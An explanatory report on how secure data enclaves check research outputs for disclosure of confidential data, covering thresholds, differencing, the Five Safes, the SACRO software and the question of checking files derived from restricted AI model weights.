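# Output checking in secure data enclaves, and whether it could govern what researchers derive from restricted model weights

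## What secure data enclaves are and why results are checked before leaving

A secure data enclave is a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse confidential data, such as tax returns, hospital admissions, school results or genomes, without taking it away. A researcher logs in, runs an analysis in the enclave, and asks to take out only the result, such as a table, a graph or a regression. Anything a researcher asks to take out is an output. Practitioners review each output before it leaves to confirm that it does not reveal confidential information, a step they call output checking.

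Secure data enclaves have different names in different countries and fields. The usual term is research data centre at statistical agencies, trusted research environment or secure data environment among British health researchers, safe haven among Scottish ones, and secure processing environment in European Union law. Enclaves are now common. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) counts around 100 for health data in the UK alone.

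A secure data enclave lets researchers work with detailed confidential data where it is held, instead of receiving a copy. Data that public bodies collect does the most good when many people use it, but much of it comes with a promise of confidentiality. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) reports that for a long time agencies either anonymised the data before distributing it or gave confidential files to researchers who signed an agreement. Anonymising removes detail that researchers often need, and an agreement protects the data only if researchers keep to it, which the agency cannot observe.

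### A statistical enclave and a health enclave

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC), a network of locked laboratories where outside researchers work with records on individual people, households and firms. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the lab computers have no hard drives and connect to Census servers elsewhere, so no confidential Census or tax files are stored in the lab. The lab network has no internet or email. Researchers may not bring in laptops or USB sticks, or carry out handwritten notes. They have the same legal duty of confidentiality as Census employees. The duty lasts for life, and breaking it carries a penalty of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. Even revealing that a particular firm appears in the data counts as a disclosure.

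OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs for research on English patient records, keeps researchers further from the data. They write code that runs against the records, but they see only the resulting summaries. *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (Bennett Institute, 2025) explains that even a summary can accidentally identify someone, so every output is checked.

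### One table, from request to release

Suppose a researcher using OpenSAFELY has counted asthma admissions by region and age band, and wants the table for a paper. The researcher does the first check. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* requires researchers to remove any count of seven or fewer, round the rest, and calculate percentages from the rounded counts. People often calculate percentages from the unrounded counts by mistake, which can allow others to work out the exact figures.

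The researcher then submits the table through an airlock (OpenSAFELY's is named Airlock), which holds an output until someone has checked it. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* requires the researcher to explain every variable, give the size of the population behind the table, list the protections already applied, and identify any related table that someone could combine with this one. The table can have at most 5,000 rows, and no file can exceed 16 megabytes without special discussion. Until release, the researcher may not read the numbers out to a colleague or let one look over their shoulder.

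Two trained checkers now review the table independently. Like the researcher, they have no direct access to the raw records, so they rely heavily on the written context. Each marks the file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If a change is needed, the researcher makes it and resubmits. Bennett Institute staff report that most checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers have had most requests back in under seven days.

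Outputs are mostly rejected for mundane reasons. OpenSAFELY attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts, 25% to missing context and 20% to small counts that the researcher had not properly removed. These look like mistakes made by busy people, which a second reader can catch with fairly little effort.

Once both checkers approve the table, they release it to a website where the researcher's collaborators can see it. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), publishing it also requires approval from NHS England, which runs England's health service.

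The American route has the same shape but takes longer. A request to FSRDC consists of the results, a memo describing them and the samples underneath, and supporting statistics that show each sample is large enough. A local administrator and a disclosure avoidance officer must both approve it, and the officer can pass harder cases to a Disclosure Review Board. Researchers should allow at least six weeks. The reviewers also look at more than the single file:

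- They refuse results that fall outside the approved project, however harmless the numbers are.
- They discourage researchers from taking out intermediate results that will never appear in a publication, since every extra release adds some risk and uses up reviewers' time.
- They keep a cumulative count of what each project has released, so splitting a large request into small ones does not avoid the board.
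- They offer a faster route to researchers who only need to know whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

Enclaves also differ in who does the checking. At Genomics England, which holds genomes and health records for research, a dedicated team handles the simpler requests and refers others to a six-person committee, where at least two members must approve (*How we process your application to import and export data*). ERICA, an Australian system for building enclaves on commercial cloud servers, has no central checker by default. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* (Churches, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a "project controller" who approves each export. The project's chief investigator usually appoints the controller and may also fill the role, which makes the check much less independent than OpenSAFELY's. ERICA partly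 makes up for this by keeping a copy of every exported file, so that the organisation that supplied the data can inspect releases afterwards.

Output checks cover more than tables and graphs. FSRDC (2024) also requires review of notes, programs and qualitative summaries. Some enclaves ban the export of entire file types. Genomics England's *What you can and can't export* rules out binary files, meaning files that a person cannot open and read as text or a document. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets researchers use machine learning inside its enclave, the Secure Research Service, but does not let them export the model files.

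### The Five Safes

Most people who run enclaves describe their controls with a framework called the Five Safes. Staff at ONS developed it in 2003 to explain the agency's own research laboratory. It had only four parts until 2007, when "safe data" joined the list, and Desai and colleagues trace the current name to a web search that somebody in New Zealand typed in 2013. The five parts are:

- Safe projects: the data owner approves a use of the data only if it is lawful and ethical, and usually only if it has some public benefit.
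- Safe people: the owner gives access only to researchers it has reason to trust, normally after training them.
- Safe settings: the room, network and software limit what a user could do with the data, by mistake or on purpose.
- Safe data: the owner removes names, addresses and other detail that the project does not need.
- Safe outputs: a checker confirms that the results do not disclose anything about a person or firm.

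Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'* (2017), treats each of the five as a scale of safety that the data owner can set higher or lower, and judges the system by the combination. A file that anyone can download needs very safe data, because nothing else protects it. An enclave can hold extremely detailed data because the other four controls are strong. Those controls can also be slow to apply. In the year to September 2026, ONS took an average of 56 working days to get a project from application to approval, including the time researchers spent answering questions.

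The framework has spread well beyond statistics. Ritchie notes that South Australia wrote it into a 2016 law on data sharing. In July 2026 the UK government issued guidance on human genomic data, with security measures that, according to HRA's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), build on the Five Safes. (The HRA is the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England.)

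Safe outputs is the only one of the five controls that covers what permanently leaves the enclave. The other four govern who comes in, what they find there and what they can do with it, and the owner can usually tighten them later by closing an account, ending a project or removing a variable. Once a table is released, nobody can recall the copies. Under the clearance model that ONS adopted in 2024, researchers can keep a cleared output indefinitely and share it freely within the terms of their project, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Someone may later compare a released output with data that does not exist today, so Genomics England asks its reviewers to consider re-identification through other data "available now or in the future".

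Secure data enclaves check results even when the researchers are trustworthy and the setting is secure because, as Desai and colleagues argue, competent, well-meaning people make mistakes. In their reading of past breaches by academics, most were errors, and the next largest group came from researchers who ignored rules they found inconvenient. They did not find researchers breaking rules in order to identify anyone. Churches and colleagues designed ERICA on the same assumption, treating approved users as honest but fallible and outsiders as hostile. Output checking developed around this view of users. Leaving it out also carries a risk. Jefferson and Smith point out that UK Biobank had not fully put such a check in place. In 2026, somebody offered its data for sale on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba after accredited institutions had obtained it legitimately.

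Enclaves also check results to keep a promise to the people whose data they hold. Participants in the Genomics England project agreed to take part on the understanding that researchers "can only take away the answers to their questions", according to the consent terms quoted by Genomics England. Someone therefore has to decide whether each file a researcher wants to take out is an answer or part of the data.

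### Model weights and what researchers make from them

That decision is harder when the file is an AI model. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from GRAIMATTER, a UK project on releasing models from enclaves, explains that even a simple trained model is too complex for a person to read and understand. A checker can see a count of three in a table, but can't see anything comparable in a model file.

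The file contains mostly weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers start with more or less random numbers, run examples through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. The model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining them with an input. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run the model without asking the developer.

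Researchers seldom train a large model from scratch. They start from an existing one, called the base model, and can make several things from it.

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiology reports or legal contracts. This usually produces a complete new set of weights, the same size as the original set but with different values.

An adapter achieves something similar with a much smaller file. The researcher leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when added to it. In one common design, the researcher adjusts a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, using two thin grids that together hold about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is useful only to someone who also has the base model.

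In distillation, a researcher sends a model many questions, records its answers (or the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer), and trains a second model, often a smaller one, to reproduce them. The second model has its own weights and runs without the original.

Generated data is anything a model produces, such as text, images, protein sequences, or records of fictional patients. A researcher might publish it as a dataset or use it to train another model. Fine-tuned models, adapters, distilled models and generated datasets are all derived artifacts, but they differ considerably in how much of the original model they can carry.

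Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Restricted weights are a middle option in which only approved people may use the weights themselves, under conditions the holder sets. These conditions might limit the purposes of the research or the machines it runs on, and they might forbid passing anything on.

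A university group with this kind of access to a biology model might train an adapter that predicts which mutations help an enzyme survive heat, distil a small version that runs on a laptop, and generate 50,000 candidate sequences. It might then want to publish all of this with its paper so that other scientists can test the work and build on it. Who checks those files before they leave, and for what?

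Statistical enclaves protect the people and firms described in their data, whereas restrictions on model weights mainly protect against someone copying the model or misusing its capabilities.

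## How a statistical result can disclose someone's data

A table that leaves an enclave almost never names anyone, but it can still reveal something about a particular person or firm if a reader combines it with what they already know. Under the UK guidance for producers of official statistics, the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), a disclosure happens when someone recognises or learns something new about another person or organisation from released data. It isn't a disclosure when a patient spots herself in a hospital's figures, because she has learned nothing she didn't know. Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statisticians use to judge and reduce the risk of disclosure.

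*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), written for the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes identity disclosure, where a reader can tell who a figure refers to, from attribution disclosure, where the reader can attach a confidential fact to that person, such as an income or a diagnosis. Most checks concentrate on identification because readers usually have to identify someone before they can attach anything to them. The identification normally has to be exact, but an approximate fact can be enough for disclosure. If a reader can work out that the richest person in a named village earned between €740,000 and €780,000, an agency may well treat that as a disclosure, depending on how much uncertainty it wants to preserve.

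A result can also disclose something about everyone in a group, which statisticians call class disclosure. If a study reports that every student surveyed had tried cannabis, anyone who knows that a particular student took part learns that the student has tried it, without having to find that student's row in the data.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) does not count inferences about people in general as disclosure, since statistics exist to make them possible. For example, anyone who reads that about 90% of Maine's population is non-Hispanic White can guess the ethnicity of a random resident and be right nine times in ten. The line between this kind of inference and class disclosure is blurry, though. Someone who reads that 97% of a small workforce failed a drug test learns nearly as much about each worker as if the figure were 100%, and Green and colleagues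 note that some agencies extend class disclosure to "almost every" member of a group.

### Small counts

The oldest test requires a minimum number of people or firms behind every published figure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (version 1.0; Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a sector that contains two companies. If the sector's published turnover is £1,000,000 and Company A's is £400,000, Company A can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival's turnover is £600,000. If a third company brings the total to £1,200,000, Company A can work out that its two rivals have a combined turnover of £800,000, but not how it is split between them.

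Three is therefore the smallest count that protects anyone from a simple subtraction, and it works only if none of the three share what they know. Most enclaves set a higher minimum to leave a margin for error. Griffiths and colleagues use 10, following ONS, and report that data owners choose anything from 3 to 30. OpenSAFELY removes counts of seven or fewer. UK LLC, a British enclave for long-running population studies, is stricter than most. Under its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rules, reviewers reject any output with a count below 10, including zero. Ritchie (2023) acknowledges in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* that the choice of number is arbitrary. Some owners require 100 people per cell for certain datasets, mainly to signal that the data are sensitive.

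Here is a table from the same guide, showing people by education and by which quarter of the income distribution they fall in:

| Highest education | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No qualifications | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| School | 13 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| College | 15 | 28 | 76 | 51 |
| University | 2 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

With a threshold of 10, a checker would flag the counts of 2, 4 and 8. Somebody who knows one of the two low-paid graduates might recognise that person, and each of the two could learn something about the other.

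The checker also has to consider whether the people or sites counted in a table belong to the same larger unit. Seven people may all be from one family, and four doctors' surgeries may all report to the same health body, in which case the count really covers only one unit. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of supermarket branches, where a table can have many sites in every cell and still describe a single company.

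A count below the threshold often discloses nothing. Agencies regularly publish counts of two or three for rare cancers across the whole UK, because without a further breakdown it is almost impossible to work out who the patients are. Courts have sometimes agreed. In 2011, the High Court ruled that the Department of Health should publish figures on abortions after 24 weeks, which it had withheld because some were in single digits. Green and colleagues concede that there is little support for the idea that a single observation definitely exposes a known individual. They say agencies keep the cautious rule partly because it rarely damages real research and partly because a lone "1" in a table looks like a breach to the public even when it discloses nothing.

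### Everyone or no one in a cell

The zeros in the table above are a separate problem, because they show that nobody with only a school education is in the highest quarter and nobody without qualifications earns above the median. Anyone who knows that a neighbour took part and left school without qualifications can infer that the neighbour does not earn above the median. A larger sample does not prevent this, since a zero in a row of 2,000 people would reveal the same thing about all 2,000.

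Many zeros in a table are harmless. Ritchie shows a 2002 table in which no 16- or 17-year-old earned less than the minimum wage, because there was no minimum wage for that age group. Other zeros are expected, such as the number of 16-year-olds with degrees. A 1 in that cell would be far more revealing, because it would point to a child prodigy who had probably already been in the newspapers.

These cases are hard to distinguish with software or any fixed rule. If an enclave bans all figures of 0% and 100%, a researcher cannot publish "0% of this group went to college" but can still write that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% got school qualifications but nothing higher. Green and colleagues use this example to argue that a blanket ban creates the wrong incentive, because the second version reveals the same information and a checker is much less likely to notice it.

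Maximum and minimum values pose the same problem. The highest salary in a dataset usually belongs to one person, and a reader can also infer from it that everyone else in the dataset earned less.

### When one contributor dominates a total

A total can have enough contributors and still come close to revealing one contributor's figure. Suppose three firms make up a sector, with turnovers of 800, 150 and 50, and an agency publishes the total of 1,000. The firm with 150 subtracts its own figure and learns that the other two took 850 together. The smallest firm can't have negative turnover, so the largest took at most 850, which is only about 6% above its true figure.

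Statisticians test for this with the p% rule. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total and require the remainder to be at least p% of the largest. The remainder is the combined turnover of the smaller firms, which the second-largest firm does not know. The rule uses the second-largest firm because it can subtract more from the total than any other competitor. Here the remainder is 1,000 − 800 − 150 = 50. With p set at 10, it would have to be at least 80 (10% of 800), so the total fails. If the third firm had a turnover of 100, the total would pass.

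An alternative, the N-K rule, limits the share of a total that the few largest contributors can hold. Under a common setting, a total fails if the top two hold 90% or more. In the example they hold 95%, so the total fails this rule too. The two rules can give different results. Ritchie gives a list of twenty values in which the largest is 2,301, the second is 624 and the other eighteen add up to 300. Those eighteen equal 13% of the largest value, so the total passes the p% rule at 10, but the top two hold nearly 91% of the total, so it fails the N-K rule at 90.

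A checker can't see any of this in the output, because the published number is a total. Somebody has to run the test on the underlying data, and Green and colleagues report that researchers often skip this. Ritchie thinks the practical danger is small. The second-largest firm would have to know that it is second and know roughly what all the smaller firms earned, which is a lot to assume outside a market with two or three clearly dominant firms.

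### Subtracting one result from another

So far each figure has failed, or passed, by itself. Differencing is the risk that someone learns a hidden value by subtracting or combining released results that are each harmless alone. Suppose a clinic's researchers publish one paper on patients aged 18 to 64, and a second paper on the same patients that extends the age range by a year:

| Patients | Number | With hepatitis C | Without |
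|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 64 | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| Aged 18 to 65 | 41 | 15 | 26 |
| Difference: aged 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every published count is above 10, but a reader who has both papers and knows the clinic's only 65-year-old patient can work out that this person has hepatitis C.

Averages can disclose data in the same way. In Ritchie's example, a researcher reports mean earnings of £49,125 for a village of 16 people, then excludes the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each mean by the number of people gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the excluded person earned £300,000. Researchers can easily make this mistake because dropping an outlier and reporting both results is normal statistical practice.

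Green and colleagues call differencing unsolvable in theory, because a checker would have to compare each new output with everything anyone has released or will release from the same data. Checking only past outputs is still impractical. With 10,000 earlier outputs, comparing a new table with each one takes 10,000 checks, but comparing it with every pair takes about 50 million, and comparing it with every triple takes far more. Enclaves therefore compare only a manageable set, such as recent outputs by the same researcher.

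Ritchie finds very little evidence either way on how much this matters for research outputs. Official statistics are more exposed because agencies deliberately publish consistent breakdowns of the same data. Two research teams rarely define their samples the same way, so he expects the problem mostly within a single project. The problem is also a large part of the reason for thresholds of 10 where 3 would otherwise do. He argues that two tables are less likely to differ by exactly one person when every cell is bigger.

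### Suppressing, rounding and merging

A researcher whose table fails one of these tests usually has to change it, and each way of doing so loses something. Ritchie's guide works through a table of graduates, again with a threshold of 10:

| Type of education | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

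The researcher could suppress the 8 and the 4, meaning leave those cells blank, but a reader could recover the 8 by subtracting 21 from 29. The researcher must therefore also remove the totals or blank out more cells. Blanking the 21 and the 18 is enough here, because a reader can then establish only that the number of female college graduates is between 0 and 12. However, this removes two safe numbers, which cover 39 people. Statistical agencies often accept this loss because they want their totals to agree across publications. Researchers tend to resent it, and in a large table they may struggle to choose the right extra cells.

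Rounding keeps every cell. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes the number of men with a university education only slightly, from 212 to 210, but it turns the 4 into a 5, an error of 25%. The rounded table also no longer adds up, because the vocational row has 20 men and 5 women but a total of 20. Rounding most distorts figures for small groups and measures of how strongly two variables are related. Adding random noise causes broadly similar problems. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released, is the best-known way of deciding how much noise to add.

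UK training recommends merging categories as the first remedy to try. If the researcher combines college and vocational school into "other", that row has 39 men and 12 women, every cell in the table passes, and every number is exact. Researchers who merge categories also tend to use the new ones throughout a paper, which leaves fewer near-identical tables to subtract from one another. But readers can no longer compare college with vocational school, which is acceptable only if that comparison didn't matter. In a study of a small ethnic group or a rare disease, the small category may be the subject of the research, in which case merging it leaves nothing to publish.

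OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* lists the same three options. None of them fully protects against differencing, although rounding makes it harder.

### Why most regressions are safe

Much research output consists of regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as salary varies with several variables at once, such as age, education and sex. A regression produces a handful of coefficients, each estimating how much the outcome differs with one variable when the others are held fixed.

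Each regression coefficient depends on every person in the sample and on all the other coefficients. Adding one person shifts every coefficient slightly, and a reader can't work backwards to that person's salary as they could from a mean. So a regression on many observations is usually safe whatever data went into it, with two exceptions that checkers look for.

A regression can disclose someone's data if it has almost as many coefficients as people. When the two numbers are equal, the equation fits every person exactly. If the regression predicts salary, anyone who knew a participant's age, education and other predictors could use the published equation to calculate that person's salary. Checkers commonly require at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which for a simple regression means at least 10 more observations than coefficients.

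The other exception is a saturated regression, in which every explanatory variable is a category and the researcher has included every combination of them. Suppose a researcher has salaries for 500 hospital staff and uses two yes-or-no variables, surgeon and woman, plus their combination. The results might be:

- a baseline of £34,000, which is the mean for men who are not surgeons
- £61,000 more for surgeons
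- £2,000 less for women
- a further £5,000 less for women who are surgeons

Adding all four coefficients gives £88,000, the mean salary of female surgeons. If the hospital has only one, that is her salary. The regression still passes the other check because it has 496 residual degrees of freedom. Since it is equivalent to a table of four means, a checker should treat it as a table and ask for the number of people in each group. When Ritchie and his colleagues put a saturated regression like this one in an exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates missed the problem. If the researcher had also included years of experience as a numeric variable, the coefficients would no longer add up to the group means.

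### Sorting statistics by risk

Ritchie generalised this reasoning in the late 2000s by dividing statistics into safe and unsafe ones. A safe statistic, such as a regression coefficient, has no meaningful disclosure risk because of its mathematical form, so a checker can release it without studying the underlying data. An unsafe statistic, such as a frequency table or a mean, may be harmless, but a checker has to confirm that in each case.

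Two categories still left checkers with long lists of individual statistics and a rule for each. In 2023, Ritchie, Smith, Green and colleagues grouped statistics that share the same risks and the same remedies into "statbarns", short for statistical barns, on the model of a farmer sorting animals into sheds. A pie chart, a histogram and a table of counts go in the same barn. So do means and totals, because a reader who knows the sample size can turn one into the other. The main ones are:

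| Group | Class | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and percentages | Unsafe | Small cells, informative zeros, differencing |
| Means and totals | Unsafe | Few contributors, dominance, differencing |
| Maximum and minimum | Unsafe | Whether the value is informative about anyone |
| Medians and percentiles | Unsafe, low risk | Enough people on each side of the value |
| Odds and risk ratios | Unsafe, low risk | Small counts in the table behind the ratio |
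| Survival tables | Unsafe, low risk | Exact dates, extreme cases |
| Regression coefficients | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom, saturation |
| Hypothesis tests | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom |
| Standard deviation | Safe | Enough observations, and a value above zero |

By July 2025, according to *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, the scheme had 14 groups, 12 of them fully described. The evidence behind them is uneven. In the 2023 version, Ritchie rated only three groups as very well understood: counts, means and totals, and extreme values. He marked seven as provisional, meaning his team had extrapolated from other types of statistic and still had substantial work to do. A known exception applies across groups. If a sample is tiny and each answer can take only a few values, such as a score from 1 to 5, a reader can sometimes recover every answer from a statistic published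 to enough decimal places.

The "safe" label also depends on the researcher being honest. A dishonest researcher could design a regression to smuggle out a chosen value, but Ritchie sets this aside because someone who can already see the data has no need to do so. It is harder to establish whether the guidelines work than whether they are logical. According to *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019), nobody knows how well they manage risk in practice.

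### The genetic frequencies that passed every test

The best-known failure of this kind of reasoning came from genetics. People differ at millions of points in their DNA, and at each point a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant. To find variants linked to a disease, researchers compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of these points. Until 2008 they commonly published the frequency of each variant in each group. A frequency averaged over 1,000 patients has no small cell and no dominant contributor, and geneticists thought publishing it was harmless.

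Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, were working on a forensic question: whether a particular person's DNA is present in a sample that mixes many people's. Their method needs that person's own genetic data and the variant frequencies in a comparable reference population. For each variant they calculated

D = |y − p| − |y − m|

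where y is the person's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies), p is the frequency in the reference population and m is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. For someone who isn't in the mixture, D should average about zero. For someone who is, it should average slightly more, because their own DNA has pulled m towards them.

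In a group of 1,000 people, one member shifts the published frequency of a variant towards their own value by about 0.0003 on average, if the variant has a frequency of 0.3. Chance alone makes the group differ from the wider population by about 0.01, roughly 35 times as much, so the shift is too small to detect on a single variant. Over 50,000 independent variants, however, the shifts add up while the chance differences mostly cancel, and the total shift is about six times the typical chance variation. Homer and colleagues confirmed the effect in the laboratory with real DNA mixtures, and detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

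They pointed out that the same calculation works on published frequencies from a disease study. Someone with a participant's genetic data could tell that this person was among the patients and therefore had the disease. Ritchie's guide warns checkers that being in a dataset can itself be sensitive, but a test that examines one cell at a time can't catch this, since no single cell reveals who took part. The standard remedies don't help much either. There are no small counts to suppress, and rounding each frequency to two decimal places adds less error than the chance variation that the method already averages out.

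The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research and runs a large database of the results, took the frequencies off its open website in August 2008 and required researchers to apply for them, as they did for individual records. The Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew theirs.

Later, *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) found that the method wrongly flagged many people as participants when the reference population was a poor match. *On Sharing Quantitative Trait GWAS Results in an Era of Multiple-omics Data and the Limits of Genomic Privacy* (Im, Gamazon and colleagues, 2012), however, extended the attack to regression coefficients. With coefficients for enough variants, an attacker could tell whether a person had taken part and estimate the trait that the study measured, such as a cholesterol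 level. Releasing hundreds of thousands of regression coefficients from the same people is therefore unsafe, even though a single coefficient is about as safe as any statistic.

NIH relaxed its rule in November 2018 because it had concluded that the risk to most participants was low and that open results were valuable to science. Under the relaxed rule, anyone can see summary results, including variant frequencies and regression results, from most of the studies NIH holds. The institution that submits a study can mark it as sensitive, for instance because it covers a stigmatised condition or a small, isolated population, and researchers must still apply to see summary results from sensitive studies.

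## Fixed rules, expert judgement and software in output checking

Enclaves differ in how strictly they apply these tests. Under the rules-based approach, an enclave releases every output that meets all the thresholds and withholds the rest. Under the principles-based approach, which the British researchers Felix Ritchie and Mark Elliot set out, the thresholds are a starting point. A researcher may argue that an output that misses a threshold is safe, but the checker makes the final decision and may also withhold an output that meets them all.

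The two approaches treat most outputs alike. SACRO, a British project to automate part of output checking, reported in its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) that UK enclaves generally follow the principles-based approach but still clear most outputs with simple, cautious rules of thumb. This leaves checkers time for the exceptions. When the project team asked enclave staff how often exceptions came up, some said most weeks and others said every few weeks. The most common reasons for exceptions were small counts and differencing.

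### Where a fixed rule goes wrong

An enclave might ban every zero in a table, because an empty cell can reveal something about everyone in a group. Green and colleagues give two examples of zeros this rule would block, both in tables of incomes in a poor former mining town. In the first, the empty cell is the top band, over €500 million a year. Nobody could learn anything from that zero, which they class as disclosive only in a technical sense. In the second, the table shows that nobody in the town earns over €20,000. That reveals a lot about every resident, but it may also be the study's most important finding. A person can tell the two cases apart in seconds, but the rule blocks both. Under the principles-based approach, the checker would approve the first table and debate the second with the researcher.

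Fixed rules also let through results that they should stop. Suppose an enclave requires every figure to be based on at least 10 people. A researcher reports that the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 in a survey was €25,000, and later that the highest among people aged 18 to 24 was €35,000. Each figure is based on hundreds of people, so both pass. But a reader who has both can infer that a 24-year-old earned €35,000, and if the survey included only one 24-year-old, the reader knows whose salary it is.

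The enclave could close this gap by banning maximum values, but that would also block harmless ones, such as a maximum age of 65 in a medical trial that admitted nobody older. Each new rule that catches a disclosure also catches some results that disclose nothing. A checker using judgement can stop the disclosures and release the harmless results, but only with enough information. A checker who sees only the second salary figure, for example, has no reason to stop it.

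The case for fixed rules is mostly practical. Researchers know in advance what they can take out, and two checkers looking at the same table should reach the same answer. Checkers need less training, and junior staff don't have to win arguments with senior researchers who are facing deadlines. Fixed rules are also the natural choice where no person reads each result. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that DataSHIELD, software that lets researchers send commands to data they cannot see, takes a strictly rules-based approach.

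The principles-based approach takes more work per difficult case and depends on the checker's skill and incentives. Those incentives favour refusal, because a checker who releases something disclosive may have to explain it to a regulator, while one who refuses something harmless usually faces only a complaint from the researcher. If checkers respond by refusing every exception, the enclave is in effect applying fixed rules. Still, if exceptions come up only every week or few weeks, few outputs need the extra judgement, and it seems worthwhile to avoid losing good research to a threshold that everyone admits is arbitrary.

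### Two checkers, and what a second one adds

Two trained staff usually check each output before release. Reading one output should take minutes, but SACRO reports that in some enclaves researchers can wait up to ten days because of the volume of requests. The second check roughly doubles the labour, so it matters how many problems that check catches.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each overlooks one problem in 20, and their oversights are unrelated, both will overlook only one in 400. This is roughly true of slips, such as missing a small count on the fourth page of a long file. But some problems are hard for almost everyone. Most candidates in Ritchie's exam for output checkers missed a regression that was really a table of means. If 80% of checkers would miss a problem like that, two working independently will both miss it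 64% of the time. Better training would help more with such problems than a second checker.

The checkers also need to be independent of the researcher, especially under the principles-based approach. Researchers can honestly apply a rule such as "no count below 10" to their own work because it is only arithmetic, but someone who wants a paper published is badly placed to judge whether a count of six is safe in context. Not all enclaves require this independence. Green and colleagues found that research data centres differ in whether they check all output and whether researchers can apply the checks and make the release decision themselves.

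Independent checkers can have less information to work with. OpenSAFELY's checkers never see the patient records, so they can't test for themselves whether one contributor dominates a total.

The 2023 statement asks enclaves to monitor the error rates of both people and software, for instance by recording incidents or counting how often the first checker stops an output. Both measures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so they would miss a disclosive table that two checkers approved and no reader exploited. An enclave could get closer to the true rate by adding outputs with known faults to the queue and counting how many are approved, which is roughly what Ritchie's exam did.

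### How ACRO and SACRO work

Checkers spend much of their day on work that a computer could do, such as looking for small numbers in tables. Green, Ritchie and Smith built a prototype called ACRO (automatic checking of research outputs) for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In 2023 a larger British team led by Jim Smith at the University of the West of England developed it into SACRO (the added S stands for "semi"). SACRO includes both ACRO, which runs the analysis and the tests, and the program in which a person reviews the results.

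Smith and colleagues describe a process that starts before the researcher has produced anything:

1. The enclave writes a short settings file for each dataset, which states how much risk it will accept, for example a minimum count of 10.
2. The researcher runs a slightly altered version of a familiar command. In the statistical language R, `table()` becomes `acro_table()`. The new command is a wrapper: it performs the ordinary analysis and adds a disclosure test around it.
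3. The software works out what type of statistic the command produces and runs the tests for that type. The types are the statbarns that Ritchie's team had defined.
4. The software marks the output and shows the researcher at once which test it failed and where. The researcher can redesign the table, or let the software blank the failing cells and recalculate the totals. The researcher can also leave the output as it is and write a request for an exception.
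5. When the researcher finishes the session, the software asks again for a reason for each output that is still marked. It then bundles the outputs, test results and comments into one package.
6. A human checker opens the package in a separate viewer, which highlights the cells of concern, and decides what to release.

For the table of education and income in the previous section, the researcher would see a warning about the three small counts seconds after running the command. Under a purely manual system, the same warning might arrive a week later, when the researcher may already have written half a paper based on the table. Most rejections at OpenSAFELY come from mundane mistakes, so the early warning may save more time than anything the software does for the checker.

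The software also runs where the data is, which gives it an advantage over a checker who never sees the records. Green and colleagues point out that testing for a dominant contributor is a fixed calculation, so a program could run it every time. A program can also confirm that a table includes every category. For example, if a clinic reports only that 117 of its 120 patients recovered, the published count is large, but the omitted count of patients who did not recover is 3.

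Green and colleagues expected more trouble with zeros and with differencing. To detect the problem with the two maximum salaries, a program has to encode the fact that the group aged 18 to 24 includes everyone in the group aged 18 to 23. It also has to account for ageing, because a reader could not confidently subtract one figure from the other if they came from surveys some months apart. There are ways to attach this kind of meaning to variables, but the team did not think they could do it for all of Eurostat's datasets within their project's time and budget.

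Researchers can add text, program code or the results of an unusual analysis to the package, and the checker has to assess these without an automatic test. The team also built tools, now known as SACRO-ML, that test trained models.

### Trials, and the 2023 statement on automation

The most informative trial took place at the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a health enclave in Scotland. Its staff compared SACRO with human checking on finished projects, using the real data, the researchers' code and the files the researchers had asked to release. They tried the system as both researchers and checkers, found it as accurate as a human checker in both roles, and planned to build it into their own process.

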